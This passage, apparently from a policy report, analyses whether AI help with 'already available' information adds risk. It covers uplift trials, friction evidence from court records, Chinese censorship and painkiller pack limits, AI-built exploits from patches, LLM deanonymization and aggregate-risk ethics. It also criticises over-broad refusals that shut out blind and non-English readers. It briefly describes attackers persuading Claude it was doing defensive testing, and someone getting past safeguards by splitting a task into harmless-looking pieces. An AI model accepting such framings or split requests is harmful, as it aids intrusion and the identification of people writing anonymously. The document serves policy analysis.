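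Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a response to the trial, argues that experts will become dangerous with AI's help before novices do. Anthropic has since tested experts in a 2026 trial for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Biologists with PhDs averaged 64% on planning tasks with a model and 37% with the internet alone, though even the best plans were not fully workable. That is a substantial gain for people who could already read the literature. Like Anthropic's earlier trial, though, this one measured plans. METR thinks trials with expert teams will be much harder to design, partly because success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure.

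The internet group also worked under restrictions that few people face. Hong and colleagues blocked even the AI summaries that search engines now show, and nobody in either group could post a question on a forum or email a friend. The trials also compare access to several AI systems with access to none. Because free chatbots are so common, this comparison probably overstates what a single company's refusal would prevent. On the other hand, the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, so the trial could not show whether AI helps people obtain them.

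Finally, every trial so far has tested a whole assistant rather than each kind of help separately. A participant with a chatbot can have it find a paper, summarize it, explain a word and diagnose a failure. We can't tell which kind of help made the difference if she succeeds, and if she fails, bad advice of one kind may have offset useful help of another. We therefore can't use the results to judge whether OpenAI is right to permit translation and forbid correction.

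### A trial that separates the transformations

A better trial would give everyone the same documents and vary only what AI had done to them. Suppose the task is to repair an old sewing machine. Each participant gets a broken machine, tools, spare parts and a packet with an 80-page Finnish service manual and three bulletins. No participant reads Finnish. The researchers plant one wrong measurement in the manual. Everyone can use a search engine and a free translation program.

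Before the trial, the researchers have a model prepare three kinds of help: an English translation, a two-page summary, and a correction of the wrong measurement. The researchers randomly decide whether each participant gets each kind, independently of the others, which makes eight groups, from no help to all three. Participants who get a summary but no translation must get the summary in Finnish, because an English summary would also translate some of the manual. A summary of an uncorrected manual must keep the error. Participants can't chat with the model, so their skill at asking questions doesn't affect the result.

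This design is efficient because each person takes part in all three comparisons. It also shows how the kinds of help combine, which separate trials would miss. As an invented example, suppose translation raises the chance of reading the manual well enough from 0.7 to 0.95, the summary raises the chance of selecting the right procedure from 0.7 to 0.9, and the correction raises the chance of using the right measurement from 0.5 to 0.9. The chance of then carrying out the repair is 0.8 for everyone. About 20% of people with no help would succeed, compared with about 62% of those with all three kinds. The next table shows the results for each kind of help, averaged over the other two.

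| Help | Success without it | Success with it | Participants needed in total for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 31% | 43% | About 460 |
| Summary | 32% | 42% | About 670 |
| Correction | 26% | 48% | About 125 |

With about 84 people in each of the eight groups, the researchers would have at least an 80% chance of detecting each effect. They should first try the task on a few dozen people, because if hardly anyone can repair the machine, they won't detect an effect even with a good design. As in the earlier proposal for testing corrections, the judges shouldn't know what help each person received, and the researchers should count attempts.

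In a second round, half the participants could use a free chatbot instead of the free translation program. If the prepared translation then added almost nothing but the correction still added a lot, that would support OpenAI's distinction. If the summary added as much as the correction, it would be harder to justify permitting one and forbidding the other.

A trial with a sewing machine can't measure how many people could make a weapon, and growing cells takes skills that mending a machine does not. The size of each effect would also depend on how bad the scan was, how rare the language was and how well the error was hidden. The researchers could vary these, for example by giving some participants a clean scan of a German manual and others a crooked scan of a Lao one. That would show when a translation determines whether people succeed, rather than just making the task easier.

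## Court records, censorship and pill packs as evidence on friction

Everyone in the trials had already agreed to try. Outside a trial, many people who could find and use public information never start, because the work looks tedious or they don't know how to begin. If small obstacles stop people, a tool that removes them can lead to more harm without making anyone more skilled. Lawyers and social scientists studied such obstacles in court records, internet censorship and painkiller sales long before chatbots existed.

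### Charles Medico's criminal record

In the 1980s the FBI kept summaries of criminal records, known as rap sheets, on more than 24 million people. A CBS reporter and a press group asked for any rap sheet on Charles Medico, whose family's company a state crime commission had linked to organized crime. They wanted only the information that was already public record. They argued that Medico had almost no privacy left to protect, because court files usually document arrests and convictions.

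In *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with the government, although two did not join the main opinion. Justice John Paul Stevens saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerized summary in one place. The government called the protection that scattered files give a person "practical obscurity". At the time, 47 states restricted access to summaries of criminal records even though the individual events in them were public.

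Stevens also pointed out that if the summaries had been freely available, nobody would have needed to ask the FBI for them. The same could be said to anyone who asks a chatbot to compile public material and then argues that the help is worthless. But asking proves only that the help is worth something to the person who asks, who may want to save ten minutes or may be unable to do the work at all.

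The ruling concerns what the government has to release, so the reporter could still visit the courthouses himself. It also concerns privacy, where a reader needs no further skill to do harm with a summary, just as with a phone number. The justices had no figures on how many people would give up on the search. They relied on common sense and on the fact that legislators had repeatedly treated summaries differently from the individual records in them.

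Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, turned the idea into a general argument. Some conduct is rare because existing technology makes it difficult, and Surden calls such barriers "latent structural constraints". His example is the Social Security numbers and financial details that appear in court files. When the files were on paper, anyone looking for this information had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the right boxes and read through thousands of pages. Searchable websites removed the need for that work. Surden considers this much like repealing a privacy law, although nobody had decided to do so.

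This weakens a common defence of helping, that a text has been in libraries for decades and no government has ever objected. Officials may have left the text alone because it was so hard to use, in which case we can infer little from their inaction about what they would want once a model can do the work in a minute. The obvious objection is that anyone who dislikes a new technology could claim that society was relying on the old inconvenience. Surden accepts that whether a particular inconvenience protects anything worth protecting is a policy question. He gives us a reason to examine an inconvenience before removing it, but no evidence that it was stopping many people.

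### Censorship by inconvenience

The Chinese government creates such friction deliberately. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017), the political scientist Margaret Roberts says that censorship in China mostly works on ordinary people as a tax on information, which they can still get if they spend some time or money. The government blocks many foreign websites, but people can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides where their traffic is going. Roberts reports surveys in which only about 3% to 5% of urban residents used one. Many of those who knew about VPNs but didn't use them said they had no reason to, didn't know how, or found it too much bother, and very few mentioned fear.

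Outside estimates of VPN use have ranged from 3% to 30% of internet users. In *Behind the Great Firewall*, Batke and Edelson (2026) narrowed that range using leaked reports from a Chinese surveillance company that monitored internet traffic in Xinjiang from January through July 2023. Foreign traffic averaged just over 4% of the total. They concluded that at least 0.4% of the region's people used VPNs each day and that the true share was probably in the low single digits.

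Xinjiang is a poor place to study inconvenience, because the government has severely punished people there just for having WhatsApp on their phones. But for a few weeks that spring, the number of WhatsApp users in the region jumped by several orders of magnitude. Batke and Edelson suspect that a new tool or a technical change briefly let the traffic through. If so, many people had already wanted to use WhatsApp and the block had been stopping them.

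Low use of VPNs could also mean that few people want the blocked content. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this by removing the cost. They recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing, 331 of whom already had tools to bypass censorship. They randomly gave two-thirds of the others a free 18-month subscription to one of the best of these tools, which normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

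Only 55% of the students who received free access and nothing else activated it, while 86% of those who won a free video-streaming account in the same study activated their account within a week. About 40% of the free-access group became active users of the tool, spending an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. But fewer than 5% of these active users regularly visited foreign news sites, which the government most wanted to keep from them.

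Another group got the same free access and four months of encouragement, including quizzes that paid $2.50 for an answer found on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. While the quizzes ran, those who had activated the tool read that site for 5.6 minutes a week. Much of the reading continued after the payments stopped, and about 23% of the group later paid to keep their access.

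The cost had therefore been keeping many students from Google but hardly any from foreign news. Removing friction only helps people who already want the material. This is reassuring about dangerous documents, because very few people want to hurt anyone. The effect of the encouragement is less reassuring, because a small push created lasting interest, much as American warnings seem to have interested al-Zawahiri. But these were elite students reading newspapers, and we may learn little from their habits about people who are considering violence.

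### Smaller packs of painkillers

Reading a foreign newspaper harms nobody, so it would be better to measure injuries. In September 1998 the British government limited packs of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) to 16 tablets in ordinary shops and 32 in pharmacies, to reduce deaths from overdoses. It put similar limits on aspirin so that people would not switch. Paracetamol remained on sale everywhere, so the limit was only an inconvenience for a determined person.

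*Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed, 2007) examined about 2,200 deaths in England and Wales between 1993 and 2004. The researchers fitted separate trend lines to the years before and after the limits, then looked for a sudden drop between them. The death rate, which had peaked at 8.8 per million people in 1997, fell by 2.69 per million, and chance is very unlikely to explain the fall. However, deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants fell in a similar way, so the researchers found little evidence that the limits had caused the decline.

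In a more favourable commentary in the same journal, *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, Buckley and Gunnell (2007) noted that deaths had averaged 212 a year before the limits and 154 afterwards, and thought readers might be puzzled by the negative conclusion. Aspirin is a weak comparison because its packs shrank too. Antidepressants, which require a prescription and were not subject to the new limits, are a better one. But Morgan and colleagues also compared paracetamol with suicides that did not involve drugs, and paracetamol deaths fell significantly more at the time of the change. Their data seem to me to fit a modest effect about as well as no effect.

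Later evidence suggests, on balance, that the limits had an effect. A 2025 overview of earlier reviews, *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, reports that hospital admissions for self-poisoning fell by 11% to 31% in five of six studies. Early evidence on deaths was mixed, partly because many studies followed people for only a year or two, but later studies linked the limits to fewer deaths. However, *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* notes that the benefits did not appear in Scotland. *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses* reports that hospitals there still admit about 5,800 people a year for paracetamol poisoning.

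The pack-size limits probably prevented some deaths in England and Wales, though the number is uncertain. The likely reason is that a suicidal crisis often passes, and a smaller pack leaves less of the drug at hand while it lasts. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, an Australian study, supports smaller packs for this reason. It expresses doubt that they will reduce repeated self-poisoning, and recommends better care afterwards to address that.

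### A threshold model

These cases fit a simple model. Measure a person's motivation by the number of hours she is willing to spend on a task. She proceeds if her motivation exceeds the cost:

number who proceed = number interested × P(motivation > cost)

Suppose 10,000 people are mildly interested in some harmful project. If it takes 40 hours, 1% of them go ahead. If an AI system cuts the time to one hour, 10% do.

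10,000 × 0.01 = 100

10,000 × 0.10 = 1,000

The same facts were available in both cases, but ten times as many people used them with the AI system. The system gave the extra 900 people uplift, even though nothing prevented them from doing the 40 hours of work without it. A baseline includes the time we assume a person will spend. These people would spend only one evening, and one evening's work without the system would have produced nothing.

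The effect of making something easier to get depends on how many people want it enough to get it the easier way but not the harder way. Almost nobody in Beijing felt that way about foreign news, so easier access changed almost nothing. A large share of the students did feel that way about Google.

Friction also gives people time to reconsider. Say that the 40 hours take 20 evenings, and that on each evening there is a 10% chance that the person loses interest or thinks better of it. The share who finish is then

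0.9^20 = 0.12

so only about 12 of the 100 finish, compared with 900 of the 1,000 who need a single evening. A tenfold difference in the number who start becomes a 74-fold difference in the number who finish.

Skill works in the opposite direction. Anybody who gets through 20 evenings of technical reading has probably learned something, and may have known a good deal to begin with. If those 12 people each have a 20% chance of succeeding at the next step, and the 900 each have a 0.5% chance, we should expect about 2.4 successes from the first group and 4.5 from the second. The number of successes therefore less than doubles, although 75 times as many people have a finished document.

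A slow search can also draw attention to the person searching, as Howard Morland's interviews did. Someone with worse intentions might have to approach librarians, suppliers and former colleagues. If each of 15 such contacts has a 2% chance of leading to a police report, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26%. Asking a chatbot avoids most of those contacts, although the company that runs it may notice suspicious questions.

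### Does a refusal add much friction?

The British limits on pack size applied to every shop in the country on the same day. An AI company that refuses a request is more like a single shop that sells small packs while its neighbours keep selling large ones. How much friction the refusal adds therefore depends on the person's next best option.

To estimate this, we need to know how many people would proceed for each amount of time required between one and 40 hours. Suppose that each halving of the time raises the number of people by the same percentage. To fit the two figures above, that percentage has to be about 54%.

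| What the person can do | Hours needed | People who proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Use the first chatbot, which agrees to help | 1 | 1,000 |
| Switch to another chatbot that agrees | 1 hour 10 minutes | About 910 |
| Set up a model on her own computer | 6 | About 330 |
| Work from the original sources | 40 | 100 |

If a second chatbot is willing to help, the first one's refusal stops only about 90 people. If every chatbot refuses, the number who go ahead falls by two-thirds, or by nine-tenths if the models people can run themselves aren't good enough either. In this calculation, the last hours saved matter most. Cutting the task from 40 hours to 20 adds about 50 people, while cutting it from two hours to one adds about 350. A company that makes an already quick task slightly quicker could therefore have more effect than one that halves a very long task.

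None of the AI trials and tests described earlier followed people after a refusal to see whether they switched to another tool, tried again or gave up. The closest parallel is the Chinese government's sudden block of Instagram in 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Total use from the mainland fell, but the block also prompted VPN downloads, which Roberts believes numbered in the millions. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts found that the block led more people to sites such as Twitter and Facebook, which the government had blocked for years, and that some previously apathetic users began to discuss the protests.

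A chatbot's refusal could have either effect. Many people will stop at the first refusal, as many Chinese users do at a blocked page. But someone used to having a chatbot translate everything she gives it has a habit much like that of the Instagram users. If she moves to an unfiltered model to get one document translated, she can use it for her next request too. A refusal doesn't disrupt any such habit for a person who has never relied on a chatbot for this kind of work.

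Determined and skilled people will put in whatever effort is needed. In China, people who get around censorship are typically richer, better educated and more interested in politics than those who don't. Friction mainly stops less committed and less capable people, who matter most when there are many of them and the remaining steps are easy.

The painkiller evidence is about impulsive acts, so it applies best to the few AI requests that are also impulsive, such as a question about how to work a gun from someone already on his way to use it. An hour's delay might be enough to stop him. It would matter little to someone spending a year on a weapon, though he would also have many chances to give up. The British limits on pack sizes therefore don't show that a refusal would stop a long project. The evidence from censorship is a little closer to that case, because people in China face the same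 inconvenience every day, and most of them put up with it instead of getting around it.

### What friction costs everyone else

Surden points out that this kind of friction is "over-inclusive", meaning that it blocks harmless and even desirable conduct along with the kind we want to prevent. In the earlier example, 1,000 people paste in the same document and five of them mean harm. If a refusal delays each person by half an hour, the 995 honest people lose about 500 hours between them, and the other five lose two and a half. That may be justified if the document could help kill thousands of people and the delay would stop at least one of the five, but it is clearly not justified if all five just open another chatbot.

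Roberts calls Chinese censorship a regressive tax, because educated and affluent people can avoid it and others can't. The students in Beijing who already had their own tools came from richer families than those who didn't. Refusals by AI systems probably have a similar effect. A student at a well-funded university who can't get a summary of a toxicology paper can ask her supervisor, while someone studying alone may have nobody to ask.

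A refusal may prevent a disabled reader from reading a document at all, which is a bigger problem than lost time. Suppose a blind student needs a chapter on poisons that exists only as a scan. Her screen reader can't read a picture of a page, so she asks a chatbot to turn it into text. If the chatbot refuses because of the subject and the scan is too poor for simpler tools, she can't read a chapter that her sighted classmates can.

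Language has much the same effect. A farm worker who reads only Lao may need a pesticide's safety sheet translated, and the sheet is full of warnings about how the chemical injures people. An English speaker can read the original. The small models that people can run themselves handle Lao badly, so a refusal by a leading model might leave the worker without a usable translation. People with the fewest alternatives gain the most from help, whether they are honest or not, and a company usually can't limit that help to the honest ones.

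Safety researchers meet refusals more often than anyone because they study dangerous text. A team that wants to train a filter may need to translate or classify thousands of harmful passages. But it can set up an unfiltered model once and spread the effort over all of them, much as Chu and colleagues used an uncensored model to write their test texts. A well-organized attacker can do the same, so a blanket refusal may most harm people who have a single document and an ordinary reason to read it.

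Surden suggests that when technology removes an accidental barrier, policymakers should replace it with one aimed more precisely at the conduct they want to stop. For an AI company, that could mean translating the pesticide sheet and the chapter on poisons while refusing a short list of documents that could help someone cause mass deaths. Few honest people would need those documents, and the company could create a way for researchers who do to verify their identity.

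## Security advisories, anonymous accounts and help repeated at scale

A short list of forbidden documents does little about harm that builds up from ordinary ones, such as a web browser's latest bug fix or a stranger's comments about films. Someone who has a model work through enough of these can end up with working attacks on other people's computers, or with the names of people who thought they were writing anonymously. Each request may add very little, so the quantity to watch is aggregate risk, the total expected harm from all the requests together.

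### From a published fix to a working attack

When software makers learn of a security flaw, they usually release a fix, called a patch, and a public notice describing the flaw. Users need the notice to know they should update, but attackers can also read it and use the flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could turn a public security advisory into a working attack by itself. The researchers built an agent, a model that can use tools such as a web browser, and tested it on 15 real flaws in copies of the affected software. With the public description and five attempts per flaw, GPT-4 succeeded on 13 of the 15 (87%). Without the description, it succeeded on one (7%). Nine other models failed on all 15 even with the description, and so did two widely used scanning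 programs.

So the notice was worth little without a capable model, and the model was worth little without the notice. The description also did more than show the agent where to look. Without it, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in a third of the cases, but it could exploit only one of those. (One of its two failures with the description involved a flaw whose details were in Chinese, which may have confused it.)

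There was no human comparison group. The researchers guessed that an expert would need half an hour per flaw at $50 an hour, or $25, compared with $8.80 for GPT-4. If that is right, the agent saved about $16 per flaw for anyone who already had a willing expert, but finding such an expert is presumably much harder than paying the $25.

GPT-4 is now outdated. In June 2026, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues reported in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* what Anthropic's newer models could do with the patches themselves. Comparing a program before and after a patch shows what the maker changed, and so roughly where the flaw was. This used to be slow work for specialists. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch, and in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit.

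The researchers gave six models 18 patches for Mozilla's Firefox browser. Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, built working attacks from eight of the patches in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla puts fixes in its public source code before it sends them to users. An attacker who had started when Mozilla posted the first of those fixes would have had an attack 18 days before the repaired browser came out.

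Windows should be harder, because Microsoft keeps its source code secret. Mythos Preview used 21 Windows patches to build eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. According to SecurityWeek, it finished all eight within 18 hours. The attacks cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. None of the other models built one, so the usual reply that simpler tools would have done the same job was false for these flaws in June 2026, though it will become true as other models catch up.

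In these tests, Anthropic had switched off the models' safeguards, and the Firefox attacks worked against only one component of the browser. The tests also left out finding targets, reaching them and avoiding detection, all of which a real attacker must do. They again had no human team for comparison. But an attack counted only if it succeeded on a vulnerable copy of the software, so the results don't depend on anyone's opinion of how dangerous an answer looked.

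Turning a patch into an attack starts from public text, as translation does, but it produces a program that did not exist before, so the availability argument's third premise is false here. The task is closer to inferring missing parts, which OpenAI forbids, than to translating, which it permits.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes much more ordinary transformations, in which models summarized people's posts, searched for similar profiles and compared the results. The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent with web search who each person was. The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67% of the total (its recall). It named 25 wrongly and mostly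 declined to guess about the rest, so 90% of the answers it gave were right (its precision). Each search cost between $1 and $4.

A second experiment tested whether models could match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. With settings strict enough that 99% of the matches were correct, the models found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method, which compared lists of attributes such as cities and employers, found 0.1%.

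The researchers also split each Reddit user's posts about films into two pretend accounts and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both halves, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Dozens of remarks about films that individually reveal almost nothing can together be enough to pick one person out of nearly 10,000.

Every input to the Hacker News searches was public. Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator would recognize the same clues, but that models have changed the cost of the work. They conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous accounts. If an investigator needs three hours per account and charges $50 an hour, naming the members of a forum with 10,000 accounts would cost $1.5 million, while the agent would cost at most $40,000. A stalker with a single target saves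 an afternoon, while a government can now afford to identify the people criticizing it on that forum.

These results probably overstate how many people an attacker would find. People who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying very hard to hide, and everyone in the first experiment had a public profile to find. Suppose instead that a search could identify the owners of only 100 of 1,000 accounts. If the agent still finds 67% of those and still guesses wrongly for about 7.4% of all accounts, it will name 67 people correctly and 74 wrongly. More than half of its identifications would then be wrong, which could put uninvolved people in danger if whoever paid for the search is violent.

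The researchers also tried the agent on real interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent seems to have identified nine correctly and two wrongly, though nobody could fully verify the matches. In earlier work, Li got past a model's safeguards on the same interviews by breaking the job into harmless-looking tasks. A model that judges each task separately has little reason to refuse, because recruiters and librarians ask for the same things every day.

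### Thirty targets at once

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that used the company's own model, Claude. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss. The attackers persuaded Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation, which targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them, Qasim (2025) reported in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*.

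A state-sponsored group can presumably break into a company without a chatbot, so Claude may have added little to its chance of success against any one target. But if people have to do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff can pursue five to ten times as many organizations.

That calculation assumes that the work left to people was no harder than the work Claude did, which we can't infer from the percentage alone. If Claude did 85% of the steps but people made all the difficult decisions, the group would still have needed nearly as many experts, and the gain would have been far smaller. The 80% to 90% figure is also Anthropic's estimate of what happened on its own systems.

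### One success in ten million requests

Aggregate risk is a product of four numbers:

expected harm = requests × share who are malicious × uplift per person × harm per success

Suppose that a model receives 10 million requests of some kind, each from a different person, that one sender in 100,000 means harm, and that the help adds one percentage point to each such person's chance of success. Then

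10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.01 = 1

so the company should expect one extra success. It isn't certain to get one. If the 100 malicious people succeed or fail independently, and would all have failed without help, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

On average across everyone who asks, each request adds a one-in-ten-million chance of a success. A company that ignored any risk below one in a million per request would approve all 10 million requests.

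Whether it should approve them depends on the fourth number and on how much time refusing would waste for honest users. At one minute each, 10 million refusals waste about 167,000 hours, which is clearly worth it to prevent 100 deaths but not to prevent one broken window.

The least certain number is the share of senders who are malicious. For most kinds of request, nobody knows whether it is one in 10,000, which would give ten expected successes, or one in a million, which would give one-tenth of a success. A company could narrow the range by investigating a random sample of accounts, but if one sender in 100,000 is malicious, it would need to investigate hundreds of thousands of accounts to find even a few.

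### When the sum goes wrong

Multiplying like this treats every request as coming from a different person with a separate chance of success. Suppose one person makes all 100 malicious requests. If she asks for the same translation 100 times, the help may still add only one percentage point. If each answer gives her an independent 1% chance, her total chance is about 63%. If the answers are 100 steps of the same project, each may be useless without the others, but together they may take her from no chance to a good one. The number of requests in the log would be the same in all three cases.

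An answer given before a threshold is reached can look worthless, like the first correction to the bread recipe, while more help after that point may add nothing. For example, once someone has posted a working attack on a piece of software, the thousandth person to ask a model for one gains little that she couldn't download.

People may also share a bottleneck. Suppose all 100 malicious people need the same part, which nobody sells, and there is a 2% chance each year that a shop will start stocking it. With the part and the model's help, each has a 50% chance of success. The uplift per person is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, as before, and the expected number of successes is still one a year. But in most years there will be none, and in a year when the part goes on sale there will be about 50. A long period without successes would therefore be poor evidence that the help was safe.

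### Bandits, miners and torturers

A company that accepts the sum may still say that its own contribution makes no difference. Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that somebody else will do it if he doesn't.

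Glover separates the claim that an act makes hardly any difference from the claim that it makes none. He answers the first with a story about 100 armed bandits who steal the lunches of 100 villagers, one lunch each. The bandits then begin to have moral doubts, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every villager's plate. Each plate holds 100 beans, so the villagers again go hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any one villager. Glover thinks it absurd to count each bandit's harm as zero. Under his principle of divisibility, where harm is a matter of degree, someone whose act does too little harm to notice is responsible for the corresponding fraction of the noticeable harm.

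The chemist's excuse is harder to answer, because he says his choice makes no difference. Glover reasons as a consequentialist, judging acts by their consequences. As Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarizes his position, an act that genuinely makes no difference isn't wrong. But he warns that people overlook side effects. The chemist could have done useful research instead, and a refusal on principle might influence his colleagues. Glover also describes spirals, in which each person's choice changes what others do. For example, a political party that loses votes looks hopeless and so loses more.

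AI companies could easily create such a spiral. Each time one agrees to a request, the next has more reason to say that the help is available anyway. By the time the last company decides, that argument may be sound, but only because the others relied on it.

Derek Parfit (1984) takes up the same problem in a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* on "moral mathematics", where one of the mistakes he describes is crediting each member of a group with an equal share of the result. Suppose four people are enough to rescue 100 trapped miners, and four are already going. If you join them, your share is 20 lives, even though your help saved nobody. You would do better to go elsewhere and save ten people by yourself. For the same reason, dividing the total harm among all the companies that helped doesn't show how much one company's help added.

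The second mistake Parfit identifies is to consider only the effects of single acts. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can say that his own shot changed nothing. Parfit replied that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He made a similar point with 1,000 torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of each of 1,000 victims by an amount too small to feel.

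Readers may disagree about whether a pain that nobody can feel is a harm, but dangerous requests to a chatbot rarely raise that question. Nearly all of them lead to no harm, but occasionally one contributes to something terrible. Dismissing the risk from a single request would be another mistake Parfit describes, ignoring very small chances. He imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. If each of a reactor's many components has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, and there are many reactors, there will be a catastrophe fairly soon.

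Parfit later withdrew part of his argument in *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft. He concluded that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what a group does together, since it is enough to ask what each person had reason to expect from his own act. He also noted that the effect of one more act can differ from the average effect of all the acts.

The earlier figures for people who switch chatbots show how large that difference can be. Suppose there are only two chatbots and everyone tries the same one first. If both help, 1,000 people go ahead with a harmful project. If only the first refuses, about 910 go ahead. If only the second refuses, all 1,000 still go ahead, because the first has already helped them. If both refuse, about 330 go ahead. The two refusals together stop about 670 people, compared with about 90 for the first alone. Whether the second company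 should refuse therefore depends heavily on what it expects the first to do. If the first is going to help anyway, a refusal by the second inconveniences its honest users without stopping anyone.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defends the appeal to single acts with an example about a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands should therefore expect her purchase to add one chicken to the order on average (1/25 × 25), just as if the butcher replaced each bird separately.

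Budolfson objects to this kind of calculation in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. He argues that real supply chains contain buffers, so a single purchase may be far less likely to change an order than simple division suggests. For AI, the buffers are the other tools that would have supplied the same help. But for the 21 Windows patches in June 2026, the models Anthropic tested provided hardly any buffer.

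### One model answering everyone

A librarian asked to translate a page for a stranger has to judge only one person. She can look at him, ask what he wants it for and remember whether he came in yesterday. Some librarians are stricter than others, so across a country their mistakes partly cancel out.

A model gives much the same answer to everyone who sends the same request, so if its developer makes a mistake in deciding how it should treat patches or forum posts, that mistake is repeated in millions of cases. This is the reasoning behind Anthropic's exercise of imagining 1,000 senders. The developer is like an official setting a speed limit. A driver can reasonably ignore a one-in-ten-million chance of killing somebody on the way to the shops, but the official can't, because drivers will make the trip 10 million times. The official must also count the time all those drivers would lose under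 a lower limit.

The company has less power than the official, since its users can go elsewhere, but the comparison is still useful. An official cares about the pattern of use as well as the single trip, and a company can likewise look for an account that has sent 100 small parts of one large task. An official also cares about how reliably a rule works. If a model refuses a request nine times in ten, a person who sends it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming that each attempt is independent.

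### Faster attacks and faster repairs

Defenders can use the same models. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes agents that find the faulty part of a program, write a patch and test it. It also notes that teams in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, built systems that both detect and repair flaws. If a developer finds and fixes a flaw before releasing the software, attackers have no patch to study.

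A patch protects nobody until people install it. For the Firefox flaws that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median wait between the public fix and the release was 19 days, and Firefox is unusually quick. With Microsoft's automatic service for organizations, a Windows patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of the computers, which must restart by day 11. Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows attacks before any of those computers received the update.

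To see how much speed matters, suppose a fixed share of the unpatched computers gets the patch each day. The table gives the share of computers still exposed when an attack is ready.

| Attack ready after | 90% patched in 1 day | 90% patched in 7 days | 90% patched in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 hours | 18% | 78% | 99% |
| 14 days | Almost 0 | 1% | 84% |
| 59 days | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 47% |

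Faster attacks most affect organizations that update within a week. They were nearly safe from an attack that took two weeks to arrive, but one that arrives within a day reaches most of their computers before they are updated. Patching within a day would restore much of that safety, but not all. Speed alone matters less for hospital equipment and factory controls, which may wait months for an update and were already exposed to two-week attacks. The lower cost of attacks may matter more for them. When each attack took weeks of an expert's time, attackers had to choose the most profitable flaws, but at $2,000 each they can afford to exploit others.

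Defenders also choose which flaws to fix first, and the ratings that guide them are out of date. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed the machine using 13 of those 14 and took full control with one. A defender with access to such a model could test each flaw and fix the dangerous ones first, which is a strong reason not to refuse this work to everyone.

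Mozilla now releases small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of roughly monthly. It is less clear whether defenders as a whole can keep up. Mogull (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos is Here*, discusses the fear that models will find and exploit unknown flaws faster than people can patch them. Xiao and colleagues recommend reducing the number of flaws, for example by rewriting critical software in programming languages that prevent common mistakes. That would help against attackers whether or not they use AI, but it will take years.

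Anonymous writers have no equivalent of a software patch. A woman who has posted on a forum about her illness under a false name could ask a model which details could identify her, then delete them, but she can't delete the copies other people have made. She could also stop posting. If enough people do that, everyone on the forum loses the conversations that made it worth reading, including people who had nothing to hide.

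## How laws and company frameworks choose the baseline

A baseline for what is "already available" needs a date, because help with Windows patches that only Claude Mythos Preview could give in June 2026 may soon come from a free model. It also has to specify who would use the content, because a specialist can understand a patch that most people can't, and what form the content is in, because two pages are easier to use than 600. Finally, someone has to decide which sources count, in particular whether a company can defend what its chatbot provides by showing that another company's chatbot provides it too.

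California's legislators have twice written a baseline for uplift into a bill, and AI companies have done the same in their safety policies. These baselines differ, so the same translation or summary can count as dangerous help under one and as no help under another.

### Two California clauses

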